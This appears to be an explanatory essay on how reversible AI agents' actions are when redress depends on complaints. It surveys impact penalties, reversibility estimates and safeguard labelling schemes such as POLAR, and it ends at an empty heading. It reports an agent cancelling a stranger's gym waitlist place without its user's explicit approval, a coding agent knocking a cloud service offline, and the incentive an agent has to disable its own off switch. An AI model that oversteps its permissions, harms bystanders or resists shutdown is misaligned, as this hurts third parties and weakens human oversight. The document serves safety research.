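# Judging how reversible an AI agent's action is when undoing it takes a complaint or an appeal

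## Reversible on paper and reversible in practice

Developers of AI systems consider whether an action can be undone when they decide how much software may do without asking, because a step that is easy to undo needs less checking beforehand than a permanent one. Many ordinary actions, such as charging a card or cancelling a booking, are undone only if the person harmed finds out what happened and objects. How reversible these actions are therefore depends partly on what people and institutions do afterwards, and records of complaints and appeals contain evidence about that.

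*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that takes in information about its surroundings, decides with some independence how to respond, and acts in pursuit of goals set by a user. The study covers 695 incidents, including one from an Australian gym that the researchers class as a case of "no effective repair".

### The waitlist case

*An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, a Next Web article based on reporting by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, describes a man who used an agent to book popular gym classes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with Anthropic's Claude as its underlying model. The man was fourth on the waitlist for one class when the agent told him he was now third. It had cancelled the place of the person at the top while testing what the gym's booking interface would allow.

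The agent took a stranger off a waitlist and could not put them back when its user told it to. The interface did not check who was asking when a request cancelled a reservation, but it refused to let one user create a reservation or join a waitlist for another. The stranger would have to rejoin at the end of the queue, and nobody appears to have told them so.

Sources disagree about whether the removal came before or after the user asked to move up the list. The Next Web places it before, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) places it after. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the event to 30 April 2026 and says the agent "reportedly" carried out the removal. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, the user, Bird, wrote that the agent could bump other members off the waitlist, but he mentioned neither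 an actual removal nor a failed attempt to reverse one. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), repeats that the agent was unable to reverse the action, but it too relies on the ABC. The evidence for the failed undo is therefore essentially one news report, which quotes the agent's own messages.

A side effect is a change that an agent causes but its task did not require. The removal was plainly a side effect if events happened in the order The Next Web gives. In Axios' order, it was a means to something the user had requested, though ASD notes that he had not explicitly approved it. One way developers try to limit side effects is with an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an agent's action changes the world. They subtract the score from the agent's reward, the number that its training or planning is meant to maximise. Some of these formulas penalise a change more heavily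 the harder it is to return to the earlier state.

The stranger in this case is the affected party, meaning the person or organisation that bears the effect of an action. The affected party is sometimes the agent's user or its operator (whoever deploys and runs it), but the stranger was neither.

### Formal and practical reversibility

*POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky actions by agents, summarises a precise definition of reversibility from research on automated planning. In STRIPS, a classical formal language for describing actions and their effects, an action is reversible if some sequence of steps can restore the state that existed before it. Formal reversibility, as the term is used here, also requires that the rules permit those steps. An action meets this definition if such steps exist, even if nobody ever takes them.

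Whether the waitlist removal was formally reversible depends on whose steps count. The agent had no permitted way to undo it. Gym staff with full control of the booking system probably could have undone it, at least until the class took place, so if their steps count, the removal was reversible on paper for several days. No published account describes anyone at the gym restoring the place. The user had the agent report the security flaw to the software provider, which may protect other members in future.

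Practical reversibility is the share of the loss from a wrong action that we can expect to be undone, given how people and institutions behave. If half of the people who suffer the same wrong recover everything and the other half recover nothing, practical reversibility is one half, even though every case was formally reversible. For the stranger at the gym, it was probably close to zero.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes machine-readable reversibility labels for agents' actions, sets a stricter test than the one from planning. It holds that a claim that an action can be restored should rest on a record of the relevant earlier state, authority to restore it, a verified recovery path, protection for later work, and a boundary that excludes irreversible effects outside the system. The existence of an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. The waitlist case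 fails most obviously on authority. Protecting later work is also difficult, because the people behind the stranger had moved up, and giving back first place would push them down again. These conditions all concern whether an attempt at recovery would succeed, but somebody still has to make the attempt.

Even a successful attempt may not bring back what the affected party had. Restoration returns the earlier state, while compensation gives something of value in its place. Putting the stranger back at the top of the list would have been restoration. A free class the following week would have been compensation, and its value would have depended on why they wanted that particular morning. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a recovery system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. The cancellation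 offsets the notification, but people may already have acted on what they read.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise work in progress, defines an action as irreversible when no compensation exists or when its cost is prohibitive. In a dispute between a customer and a company, the same action can count as reversible or irreversible under this definition, depending on whose cost is considered. For example, a refund may take a clerk one minute to issue but take the customer an afternoon on the phone to get.

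### Who does the undoing

An agent can sometimes reverse its own action. *POLAR* describes STRATUS, a design in which a dedicated undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions and uses it to revert them. This works quickly if the system still has the necessary permissions and something reveals the mistake. An operator usually has wider powers, such as restoring a backup or cancelling a whole batch of payments, but has to be watching or hear about the problem from someone.

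When reversal depends on a request from the affected party, that person may be the only one who knows the action was wrong, but has no access to the system that could correct it. Wang and colleagues observe that the person who delegates a task, the person harmed and the person who must repair the harm are often different people, and that the person harmed often had no interface to the agent.

An affected party in that position needs recourse, meaning a way to get a wrong action corrected, such as a complaint, a refund request, an internal appeal, an ombudsman (an independent official who examines complaints) or a court. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that these routes start with an identifier for the action, so an outsider can point to it without reconstructing everything the agent did. Contact points should then lead to the relevant record instead of a general feedback queue.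 The paper also recommends describing an undo by its consequences. For instance, cancelling an agent's command does not remove data the agent has already copied elsewhere.

### Reversibility and severity

A harm can be small but permanent, such as losing a place in the queue for a gym class, which nobody can give back once the class is over. A much larger harm may be almost entirely repairable. If a bank's error empties a family's savings account and the bank restores the balance within the hour, before any payment fails, little of the loss remains. Many real cases fall in between. Wang and colleagues record that Amazon's Kiro coding agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours. An operator can restore a service, but customers do not recover the working time they lost.

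Assessing an action requires estimating both the size of the possible harm and the share of it that somebody will undo. When correction depends on a complaint, the two are likely to affect each other. A person who loses $5 has less reason to spend an hour objecting than a person who loses $5,000, so the smaller loss may be less reversible in practice, even if the company offers the same refund procedure for both.

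### A wrong charge of $200

Suppose a telephone company lets an agent bill customers and charge their stored cards. The agent wrongly charges one customer $200. The company refunds customers whose complaints succeed.

On paper, this charge is easy to reverse. The payment system has a refund function, the staff have authority to use it, and the company has the money. But this customer has to go through four steps to get her $200 back.

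1. She has to notice. The charge may sit in a statement that she never opens, or carry a description that looks plausible.
2. She has to complain. That means finding the right channel and deciding that the money is worth the effort and that the company might listen.
3. She has to win. A reviewer who consults the same faulty billing record that misled the agent may turn down a perfectly sound complaint.
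4. The company has to make her whole. If the charge overdrew her bank account, a refund of exactly $200 leaves her with the overdraft fee, and a credit against future bills is of little use if she has changed provider.

Some people drop out at each step, and this loss of cases between a wrong and its correction is called attrition. The residual loss is the affected party's expected loss after recourse, including the time and money spent seeking it. For an individual customer, the final loss can exceed the original one. Someone who complains about a $200 charge and loses is worse off than someone who never notices it, because the complaint also took an afternoon.

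In the company's records, a wrong charge that no one disputes looks the same as a correct one, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that the agent bills accurately. If the company finds the mistake in its own audit, it can send the refund without waiting for the customer, and the first three steps are no longer needed. The refund transaction would be the same, but the charge would be much more reversible in practice.

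### Contesting a decision and "algorithmic recourse"

In machine learning, "recourse" usually means algorithmic recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision from an automated system. In the standard example, a person whose loan application fails learns that paying off other debts would lead to approval. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that this approach treats the decision as valid and tells the person how to change it by changing their own circumstances. Someone contesting a decision instead presumes that it may be wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it.

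For the telephone customer, algorithmic recourse might be a suggestion to switch to a cheaper plan. Her next bill would be lower, but the company would still have her $200. The stranger at the gym had a similar remedy. Rejoining at the back of the queue was the only option left, and it meant accepting the removal and starting again. Recourse in the sense of a complaint or an appeal is instead a way of contesting the decision.

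Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. It is normatively incorrect when it does not match the fact the decision maker cares about, which in the billing case is whether the customer owes the money. It is epistemically incorrect when it differs from what accurate values of the chosen data would support, at the level of risk the decision maker has accepted. A mistyped call record could make the charge wrong in both senses. But if a shop employee promised in writing to waive the fee, and the billing agent does not take such letters into account, the charge is wrong only in the first sense. The agent's data are accurate and support the charge, yet the customer does not owe the money. A reviewer who only rechecks the data will side with the agent, so the customer will win only if somebody reads the letter.

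Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that contesting a past decision is adversarial, whereas algorithmic recourse concerns future decisions and presumes cooperation. The person subject to the decision has to detect the error, and the institution may have an interest in keeping it hidden. They also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. An unexplained $200 on a bank statement might well be enough to trigger a review but not to overturn the decision.

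Their account begins with a person who has received an unfavourable decision, such as a rejected job application. That applicant knows there is something to contest. People affected by an agent's side effect may not be notified, and the stranger at the gym would have had to discover the missing booking before any question of evidence arose.

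## How impact measures calculate reversibility

The best-known impact measures come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a form that covers many of them. At every step the agent receives

r − β·d

where r is the reward for the task and d is the deviation, a number for how far the world now is from a baseline. The baseline is the state the designer has chosen for comparison. The factor β sets the price of deviation: doubling β doubles the reward that a given change has to earn to be worth making.

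A penalty on irreversible changes can still allow those the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent whose shortest route across a room would break a vase with an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Walking around the vase takes only a little longer, so a moderate penalty makes the detour worthwhile. The second agent can't avoid breaking eggs, but the reward for making the omelette can outweigh the penalty. A flat rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette regardless of the reward.

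The designer still has to choose the baseline and how to measure distance from it. Either choice can give the agent a reason to behave badly.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent started running. This works if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues show how it can fail otherwise, using a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer who will eat it. Eating the dish would irreversibly change the world from its starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. They call this interference.

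The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by stopping the meal. But this baseline creates another problem, called offsetting. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. In the inaction world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt. A billing agent with the same baseline could have a reason to refund an overcharged customer and then charge her again.

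*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own earlier action to reduce its penalty. The baseline compares the actual state with the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Both states include the effects of its earlier actions. The agent is therefore penalized for each action only once, when the action earns its reward, and cannot reduce that penalty by undoing the action later.

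Impact measures can miss delayed effects if they only compare states one step after each action. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the breakage, so the agent isn't penalized. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent simulates forward from the state after its action and from the state without it, assuming it does nothing more, and compares the two futures.

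Even with rollouts, an agent can lack an incentive to prevent harm that its earlier action set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout penalises the agent for opening the door, but once the door is open, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. The paper recommends comparing with inaction from the beginning instead. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, likewise argues that some offsetting is desirable, because people want a robot to close the door it opened.

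The same gap affects a wrong charge. Under the stepwise baseline, the charge becomes part of the comparison state as soon as the agent makes it. The agent then gets no penalty for leaving the charge in place, and refunding it may count as a new deviation.

Doing nothing is also a poor standard for comparison when it is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent stopped acting, so spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to the penalty.

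### From unreachability to relative reachability

Many measures of deviation start from reachability, which says how surely and how quickly an agent can get from one state to another. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

The terms have the following meanings.

- π is a policy, a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state.
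- N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y when it follows π.
- γ is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes slow journeys count for less. With γ at 0.99, a journey of 10 steps scores 0.90 and a journey of 100 steps scores 0.37. If the agent never arrives, the score is 0.
- E is the average over chance events, since the same policy may take a different number of steps on different occasions.
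- "Max over π" selects the policy for which that average is highest.

If γ equals 1, speed no longer matters, and R is the highest probability any policy can achieve of ever arriving. This is close to formal reversibility, because it depends on whether a way back exists.

The simplest deviation measure is unreachability. If x is the actual state and b is the baseline,

unreachability = 1 − R(x; b)

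The score ranges from 0, when the agent is already in the baseline state, to 1, when it can never return to it. Breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both make the baseline unreachable, so both score 1. When a task requires an irreversible step, the agent therefore gets no added penalty for further damage.

Relative reachability fixes this by looking at every state the agent might want to reach, instead of only the baseline:

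relative reachability = average over all states s of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

For each state s, the formula takes the reachability of s from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the actual state. It replaces negative differences with zero, so a state counts only if it has become harder to reach.

A simplified example shows how relative reachability responds to the size of a harm. Suppose a room holds 100 vases, and the agent can break any of them but repair none. The state records only which vases are intact, and γ is 1. From the untouched room, the agent can reach every combination of broken and intact vases. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the half of those combinations in which that vase is intact, so relative reachability is 0.5. Breaking a second vase raises it to 0.75, and breaking all 100 raises it almost to 1. Unreachability is 1 whether the agent breaks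 one vase or all 100.

The score rises with the damage, but not in proportion. The first broken vase adds 0.5 and the third adds only 0.125, although their owner may value them equally. The formula counts lost possibilities, and their number depends on how the designer describes the world. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about.

In one example, a box blocks an agent's way to its goal. The agent can take the shortest path by pushing the box down into a corner, where nobody can get it out, or take a slightly longer path by pushing the box to the right. It could later push the box back from the right, but it would then be standing on the other side of the box, so neither route lets it restore the exact starting state. The unreachability penalty is therefore 1 for both routes, and the agent takes the shorter one. The relative reachability penalty is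 much higher for the corner, because the agent loses every state in which the box is anywhere else. With this penalty, the agent takes the longer path.

### Attainable utility and future tasks

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. In attainable utility preservation, the designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, each of which scores the world according to a different goal. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty is

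sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing. Turner and colleagues divide this by a scaling term, such as the total the agent could attain after doing nothing, and multiply the result by a factor λ, which plays the part of β.

Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals, a clean floor and a large output of widgets, and could attain 10 points on each if it did nothing now. Spilling paint would cut the attainable score to 4 for the clean floor and 9 for the widgets. The unscaled penalty is 6 + 1 = 7, and dividing it by 20, the total attainable after doing nothing, gives 0.35. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the spill reduces the robot's reward by about 0.23 points.

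The auxiliary goals need not include what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues expected that actions that ruin many arbitrary goals would usually ruin the intended one too. In their tests, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects.

Taking the absolute difference penalises the agent for becoming better able to achieve a goal, as well as for becoming less able. A robot that is about to be shut down can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling its off switch improves its prospects on almost every goal. The absolute difference penalises that improvement, whereas relative reachability would not because it counts only losses. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that the absolute difference can also hinder the agent from making changes people want.

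Krakovna and colleagues (2020) derive a similar measure from the premise that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent receives a bonus for being able to complete a randomly drawn future task, which is to reach a particular state. This bonus alone encourages interference, such as taking food from a person because a later task might need it. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues run an imaginary second agent that has followed the baseline policy, and give the bonus only once both agents have completed the future task. When actions have no random outcomes, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

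### What the gridworld experiments found

Researchers first tested these formulas in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which the agent moves from square to square. In the 2018 study, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes in each world and chose the best of eight values of β for each penalty. The table shows which combinations produced the desired behaviour. Both measures are discounted, and relative reachability counts only losses.

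| World | Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (interference) | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sushi (interference) | Relative reachability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vase on belt (offsetting) | Unreachability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vase on belt (offsetting) | Relative reachability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Box (size of harm) | Unreachability | No | No | No |
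| Box (size of harm) | Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the starting state baseline, unreachability passes the sushi test only because the agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always 1 and doesn't affect the agent's choices.

Turner and colleagues ran five gridworld tests, including one with an off switch. An agent that planned ahead with their full penalty passed all five. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed the off-switch and offsetting tests. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used their baseline and absolute differences, which suggests that those two choices explain most of the gap.

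The 2020 study compared the future-task bonus with an older approach that rewards the agent for being able to return to the start. When the task required an irreversible step, the older approach prevented no side effects. In the largest puzzle, with three boxes, its agent caused three side effects per episode, the same as an agent with no bonus. The future-task bonus reduced this to about one. That figure comes from a neural-network approximation, because the exact calculation ran out of memory.

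In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested an impact measure in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The measure used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration. In the most chaotic of four tasks, their agent earned 111% of a standard agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. In another task, it reduced side effects by only a quarter. With a high enough impact penalty, the agent stopped moving.

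These results show that the penalties can change behaviour as intended in a simulation. They are not evidence about redress, because the damage is cornered boxes, broken vases and disturbed cells, and the simulations have no injured party who could ask someone to repair the damage.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical beyond gridworlds. An agent that sends emails and makes payments has no list of states to compare. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, note that researchers have mostly considered unwanted changes by language-model agents when evaluating those agents. Their method relies on a declared type for each tool and classes sending an email as something nobody can take back, because the recipients have read it.

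*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) comes closest to reusing the older formula. It keeps the sum of absolute differences from a cautious default action but replaces the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty's weight rises after the agent causes an observed loss and falls slightly after each step without one.

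The method therefore depends on somebody reporting losses. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that reliable feedback may be sparse. If a wrongly charged customer never complains and no one else finds the error, the system records a step without a loss and becomes a little less cautious.

*RLVP* (2026) concerns agents that call companies on a person's behalf, for example to settle a billing dispute. It penalises forbidden steps but also rewards the desired outcome, because an agent that is only penalised does best by doing nothing. The paper calls this an "inaction trap". *Revisable by Design* sorts actions by what it would take to undo or compensate for them. None of these four works calculates whether an earlier state is reachable.

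### Estimates learned from experience

An agent can also estimate reversibility from past experience, without a complete map of states. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots with a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that restores the initial state. Before the robot takes a step, the system checks the reset policy's Q-value for that step. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this value is the estimated probability that the reset will succeed. If the value is too low, the reset policy takes over from the forward policy.

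In a small gridworld, raising the required value from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of "hard" resets by 78% without lengthening training. The robot cannot do a hard reset itself, so outside a simulation a person usually has to do it. On a simulated pushing task, the method eventually reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many hard resets.

Unlike in relative reachability, the robot in this approach runs its reset policy after each attempt, so the estimate describes an undo that the robot will carry out. Eysenbach and colleagues also try to reduce how much help the robot needs from a person.

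In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) train a function h that assigns each state a number that tends to rise over time. Irreversible changes tend to happen in one order, as when an intact vase becomes a broken one, so h rises when a change is hard to reverse and stays about the same when it is easy to reverse. They subtract a multiple of the rise from the agent's reward. Breaking a hundred vases raises h roughly a hundred times as much as breaking one, so the penalty is closer to proportional to the number of vases than the relative reachability penalty was in the simplified room.

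The values of h depend on whose behaviour supplies the data. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of someone who practises kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In data from that person's work, broken vases come before mended ones, so h might represent breakage as the natural starting point. To avoid this, they collect data from an agent that acts at random, so that h reflects the environment more than one actor's habits.

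That choice makes sense for vases, but it would remove the information needed to predict a refund. Random actions would almost never lead to a successful complaint, just as they would almost never mend a pot. Whether a customer gets her money back depends on her own habits and those of other people, such as the staff who read her letter.

### The best policy and the actual policy

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, make this distinction explicit. They define the degree of reversibility of action a in state s as

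φ_K(s, a) = sup over π of the probability that the agent returns to s within K steps

"Sup" works like "max" here, so φ_K is the highest probability that any policy can achieve or approach. The paper also defines φ_π,K(s, a), which is the same probability when the agent follows one fixed policy π. φ_K is never lower than φ_π,K and can be much higher. If an assistant misfiles a document and could easily move it back but never checks, φ_K is 1 and φ_π,K is 0.

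Calculating reversibility exactly is usually difficult, so one approach is to train a classifier to predict which of two shuffled observations from the same run came first. If an agent moves back and forth between two states, the classifier can do little better than guess. If one state always comes first, the change between them is probably irreversible. The estimated reversibility of an action is the classifier's probability that the original state comes after the state the action produced.

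Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that this estimate, in its ideal form, is at least half of φ_π, the probability of ever returning under the policy that generated the data. An estimate near zero therefore means that the agent rarely returns under that policy, though another policy might. If the agent tries every available action with a probability above some minimum ρ, the estimate is also at least ρ^K/2 times φ_K, the probability of returning within K steps under the best policy.

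This second guarantee weakens quickly as an action takes more steps to undo. In the paper's example from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, one push takes at least 17 moves to reverse. If an agent tries each of four moves at least 2.5% of the time, ρ^17/2 is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. A score that low could mean that nobody can undo the push or that a skilled player can undo it in 17 moves.

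The estimates were still useful. In a world where walking on grass spoils it, an agent that rejected any action with a low reversibility score learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass during training, though it learned more slowly. Adding a penalty for irreversible moves also helped an agent solve all 1,000 levels in a Sokoban test.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises this method for judging reversibility within a fixed window of time and for using one threshold everywhere. It replaces the classifier with a running estimate of how often the agent returns to an earlier state within K steps. The choice of K would matter a great deal for complaints, because a wrong charge that normally takes six weeks to refund would look irreversible if K covered only one day.

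The closest of these quantities to practical reversibility is φ_π,K, because it measures what tends to happen when the agent follows its own policy, π. An estimate that predicts redress would also have to account for what customers, clerks and reviewers do.

### Who would have to restore the state

Suppose the billing agent that made the wrong $200 charge also has a refund tool that takes one step to use, and the designer's description of the world includes account balances but not the customer's time. The baseline is the state in which she was never charged. With γ at 0.99, the baseline's reachability is 0.99, so its unreachability is 0.01. The agent can still reach any state it could have reached from the baseline by taking one extra step, so the relative reachability penalty is also at most 0.01.

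Both results would be the same for a wrong charge of $20,000, and whether the company refunds the customer that afternoon or she never notices. The maximum in the formula covers every policy the agent could follow, including issuing a refund immediately, which the agent has no reason to do because it does not know the charge is wrong. Attainable utility has a similar weakness. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove that their penalty is small for actions the agent could easily reverse.

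Impact measures based on reachability treat the agent as the only decision maker and represent everyone else's behaviour as probabilities in the environment. If only staff can issue refunds, an accurate model would include the chance that the customer complains and the chance that the company pays, and reachability would reflect both. The formulas don't assume that customers always complain, but they need realistic probabilities, so a designer who models refunds as available on request will overestimate how reversible the action is.

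Reachability also depends on the discount factor, γ. Suppose the customer has a 1% chance of noticing the charge each month until she does, and then immediately gets a full refund. Reachability is 1 if γ is 1, because she is certain to notice eventually, but about 0.50 if γ is 0.99 per month. Neither number is the share of her loss she can expect to recover within, say, the company's 60-day limit for disputes.

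Naiff and Goel describe relative reachability and attainable utility as "indexical", meaning they measure changes in what the agent itself can attain. Such measures would have worked fairly well for the gym waitlist. The agent could not put the stranger back, so a formula that tracked the stranger's place would have scored the removal as a serious change. If the same agent had an administrator's account, the score would drop almost to zero, but the stranger would be no better off unless someone told the agent to restore the place.

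The formulas also leave out most of the burden of undoing an action. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that discounted reachability accounts for the time needed to reach a state but not for any reward lost on the way, and they suggest adding a term for that loss. The term would cover only the agent's own lost reward, so it would count the customer's afternoon on the phone only if the designer had made her time part of that reward.

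These measures are meant to limit the agent's own disruption while its instructions may still contain mistakes, not to predict redress. Turner and colleagues imagine designers who give an agent a reward function, see what goes wrong, correct the function and let the agent continue. The agent must still be able to pursue the corrected goal. The future-task approach is based on a similar scenario, in which somebody gives the agent another job in the same place.

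For that purpose, it is reasonable to assume that the agent follows the best policy. Once the designers have corrected the goal, the agent will try to achieve it, so what it could do under a good policy is a fair guide to what it will do. But this depends on somebody noticing the problem and telling the agent to fix it next. A factory owner who finds paint on the floor will probably do that. If a customer has not noticed a wrong charge, nobody has told the agent to refund it, and a penalty of 0.01 does not indicate whether she will get her $200 back.

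## How agent safeguards and official assessments label actions

Exact reachability is impractical to calculate outside simple simulations, so some safeguards use labels. Someone decides in advance how reversible each kind of action is, and software checks the label before the agent acts. Governments use similar labels to decide how much scrutiny an automated system needs. Each scheme rests on an assumption, sometimes unstated, about who or what would undo the action.

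### Reversibility Classes

*Can You Undo It?* sorts tool calls, the individual requests an agent makes to other software, into five Reversibility Classes.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the principal can write it back, and nobody outside has seen the change | Act, then notify |
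| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys it for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

The principal is whoever is acting, and an action's class depends on the authority and recovery tools the principal already has. For example, an agent working through its user's account has the same powers as that account.

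Exact restoration has three conditions:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The principal can put that state back without anyone else's intervention.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The ban on outside intervention rules out every undo that depends on a complaint. If only the telephone company's staff can refund the mistaken $200 charge, the charge belongs in R3, and the agent should ask before making it. This makes the classes stricter than a reachability formula in which refunds are available on request.

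If the agent has its own refund tool and the other consequences are limited, the charge could fall into R2, and the agent could make it without asking, within a pre-approved budget. R2 allows some difference to remain after an action is undone, as long as the principal accepts it. The principal here is the company's agent, so the customer who has to pay the overdraft fee doesn't get to decide whether a refund of exactly $200 is an acceptable equivalent. The label also doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to learn that the charge was wrong.

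R3 includes both a clerk who corrects every error within a minute and a court case that takes two years, because both involve a human or an outside process. The paper acknowledges that R3 groups recovery requiring a human with all changes to access and availability.

The gym waitlist removal would have been at least R3, because the agent could not restore the stranger's place. An agent following the suggested policy would have asked its user first, which might have prevented the removal, but the user stood to gain a place in the queue.

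### How consistent the labels are

*Can You Undo It?* gives draft labels to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to other software. The drafts put 333 tools in R0 (changes nothing), 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4 (irreversible). Tools labeled irreversible make up 57% of the 203 that change something. These figures count tools and don't measure how often agents use them or how often anyone recovers from a mistake.

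Shaad Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, reviewed 150 of the labels with AI assistance and rated 148 of the tools. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were higher (less reversible) for 67 and lower for six. An AI proposed 139 of the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches, so the review is neither an independent check nor an estimate of accuracy. The disagreement still shows how much the labels depend on interpretation. The sample included all 31 tools drafted as R1, but the review left only two tools in that class. Some differences came from assumptions about who could perform the recovery and whether outsiders would see the change.

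Many tools also come with their own hints, such as whether a call only reads data or may destroy it. In the paper, the classes converted from these hints differed from the draft labels for 118 of 481 tools. The conversion cannot produce R2 because the hints contain no information about compensation.

The paper also reports tests of specific ways to undo an action. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the original text but erased the later work in all four test files. Another experiment used Git, software that tracks versions of a project. After a colleague saved a later change, the standard undo command removed the colleague's change from the branch and left the agent's in place.

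A billing system could have the same problem. Restoring last week's account balances would remove the mistaken $200 charge, but it would also erase every payment customers had made since. An undo that the agent can perform alone may therefore affect other people, who would need recourse of their own.

### POLAR's reversibility score

*POLAR* describes a safeguard that blocks an action unless the software can first find a way to undo it. A human expert, the curator, decides in advance which of five relations applies to each tool that changes something. The curator's confidence in each choice, w, is above 0 and at most 1.

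| Relation | What the curator declares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes this one | w |
| Bounded reversibility | An exact undo works while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another tool makes up for the effect, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible consumption | The tool uses up something that nothing can restore | 0 |
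| External side effect | The effect reaches outside the system | 0 |

The loss is another number between 0 and 1 that the curator sets for a type of loss, such as a cancellation fee.

Before the agent calls a tool, POLAR checks these entries against the current state of the database. It works backwards through the proposed steps and assembles a candidate undo sequence, π. The sequence's score is the score of its weakest step:

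φ(π) = min over steps u in π of φ(u)

In the main experiments, POLAR refused a call if it found no complete undo sequence or if the score was below 0.80.

Suppose an agent plans to change a traveller's seat and book a hotel. The seat change has an exact inverse, with w at 1. The hotel booking can be cancelled, with w at 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, so that step scores 0.855. The whole plan also scores 0.855, and POLAR lets it proceed. If the agent adds an email to someone outside the system, the plan's score falls to 0 and POLAR blocks it.

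POLAR assumes that the agent will undo the action with the tools it has. The evaluated version did not run the undo sequences, and the paper calls each one a hypothesis rather than proof that recovery will succeed. A curator could enter a refund as compensation for a wrong charge and give it a high score because it returns all the money. But neither w nor the loss represents the chance that the customer will notice the charge and ask for the refund.

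A weakest-step score would also overestimate recovery through a complaint. If each of the four steps between the wrong charge and full repayment succeeds for 81% of the customers who reach it, only about 43% get through all four (0.81⁴ ≈ 0.43). The weakest-step score would still be 0.81, just above POLAR's threshold.

### POLAR's test results

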